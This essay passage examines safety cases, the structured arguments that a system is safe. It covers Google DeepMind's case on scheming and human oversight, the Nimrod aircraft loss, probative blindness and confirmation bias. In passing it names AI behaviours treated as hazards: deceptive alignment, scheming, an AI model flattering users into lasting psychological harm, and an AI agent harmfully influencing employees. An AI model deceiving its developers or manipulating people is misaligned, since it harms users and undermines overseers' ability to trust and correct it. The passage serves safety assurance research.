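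This finding concerns the definition of situational awareness, not the whole list of hazards. In a separate objection about hazards, the team said the argument assumes that every route from scheming to harm requires both abilities, even though Google DeepMind had not first listed the routes.

The team then drafted a new case with physical limits on the robots and independent checks on the code, and recorded 18 defeaters. Comparing the draft with British government guidance on human insiders revealed omissions that the team's own search for defeaters had missed. For example, the draft did not consider that an AI agent might have a harmful influence on employees.

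Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also warn of "pathological coherence", in which people make an argument consistent by leaving out awkward facts or narrowing the boundary of the system. The warehouse robot's case is consistent in this way because it ignores load, so evidence about the load on the shelves cannot contradict it. RobotCorp and its evidence are fictional, however, so the study shows that the method can find omissions but not that it leads to safer decisions.

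*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, criticizes how hazards are chosen for frontier AI safety cases. Some cases include only catastrophes, such as events causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The paper asks whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when losses reach that level, and who would decide. An AI model that flatters its users might cause psychological harm for years without reaching the threshold.

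The paper also objects that many of these authors argue mainly from tests of a finished model. An aircraft maker argues from design decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. The paper recommends identifying hazards at the start and tracking them in a log until the system goes out of use. Its own sample argument supports the claim that the system has no catastrophic impact by addressing just two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment (an AI model that only appears to share its developers' aims). The sample is only an illustration, but a real case of that form would also need a claim that the list of hazards is complete.

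### Whether partial cases cause false assurance

A company may be better off without a partial safety case if writing one creates unjustified confidence, but it needs a better case if the partial one merely leaves existing confidence in place. Most of the evidence comes from past accidents, which makes it hard to tell these two possibilities apart.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the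 safety case "missed the key dangers".

The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People held this assumption before anyone wrote the safety case, which suggests that the case failed to correct it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from an air-to-air refuelling modification, and that the loss would then have been avoided.

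MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* puts more of the blame on the use of safety cases itself. It reads the inquiry as finding that safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a "culture of paper safety". Both accounts may be right, since an expensive document can reinforce a belief that people already hold. But this is one accident reconstructed afterwards, with no comparable fleet that flew without a safety case. The British government kept safety cases and accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement on the *Nimrod Review*.

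In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance without justifying it. They identify it in past accidents and in everyday practice. One way to check for it is to ask which result would change the decision. If a company holds a hazard workshop after it has irrevocably committed to using its robots, the workshop may reassure people but cannot change the decision. Rae and Alexander's examples are case histories, so they can show that the problem exists but not how often safety work causes it.

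Using experts can add to the effect. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander point out that consulting experts, combining their opinions and using formal techniques all increase people's confidence in an analysis, and ask whether the increase is justified. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini play experts and estimate how likely eight defeaters were to hold up. Over ten runs, each estimate typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but all 50 "experts" had the same underlying knowledge, and nobody asked them about any other defeaters.

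Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticized safety cases in several works, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes confirmation bias as one of the main objections, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that avoiding this bias completely is extremely difficult or impossible.

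Rae and Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, discussed Leveson's further concern that regulators may adopt the outlook of the people who present the evidence. Ladkin asked why, if this bias is so serious, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. The challenge is reasonable, but Ladkin's message gave no data on how biased those engineers are.

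Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases. They reject another criticism because it wrongly assumes that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that safety case authors in frontier AI often do argue after the fact, so this criticism may be stronger there than in older industries.

The best test would give some reviewers a safety case with a planted omission and others the same evidence without the argument, then compare how confident they were and how many noticed the omission. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest causal evidence comes from the fault-tree experiments, in which people who saw a shortened tree also judged failures less likely overall. The missing branches caused that difference, because the groups otherwise had the same task. This makes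 it plausible that a partial safety case can raise confidence too, but judging why a car won't start is quite different from reviewing a safety case with instructions to find its flaws.

### What a written case exposes

People who have no safety case still rely on a partial model, but nobody else can inspect it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did not depend on a written argument. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could look for counterexamples to its premise about human oversight because the company had published that premise. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its defeaters. If the company had only announced that its experts considered the model safe, the reviewers would have had no premise to test.

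A company can also use confirmation bias to its advantage by asking engineers to argue that a system is unsafe. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software maker BlackBerry QNX describes doing this and having its engineers record every doubt, and reports that this exposes problems in the safety argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

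Like the failures, these successes are case histories, and they depend on who reads the safety case. A worker who installs shelves might object within a minute to the claim that checking for a held crate, a clear path and an empty shelf covers every danger. But the same worker could read the robot's three-line checklist without realizing that anyone thought it was complete.
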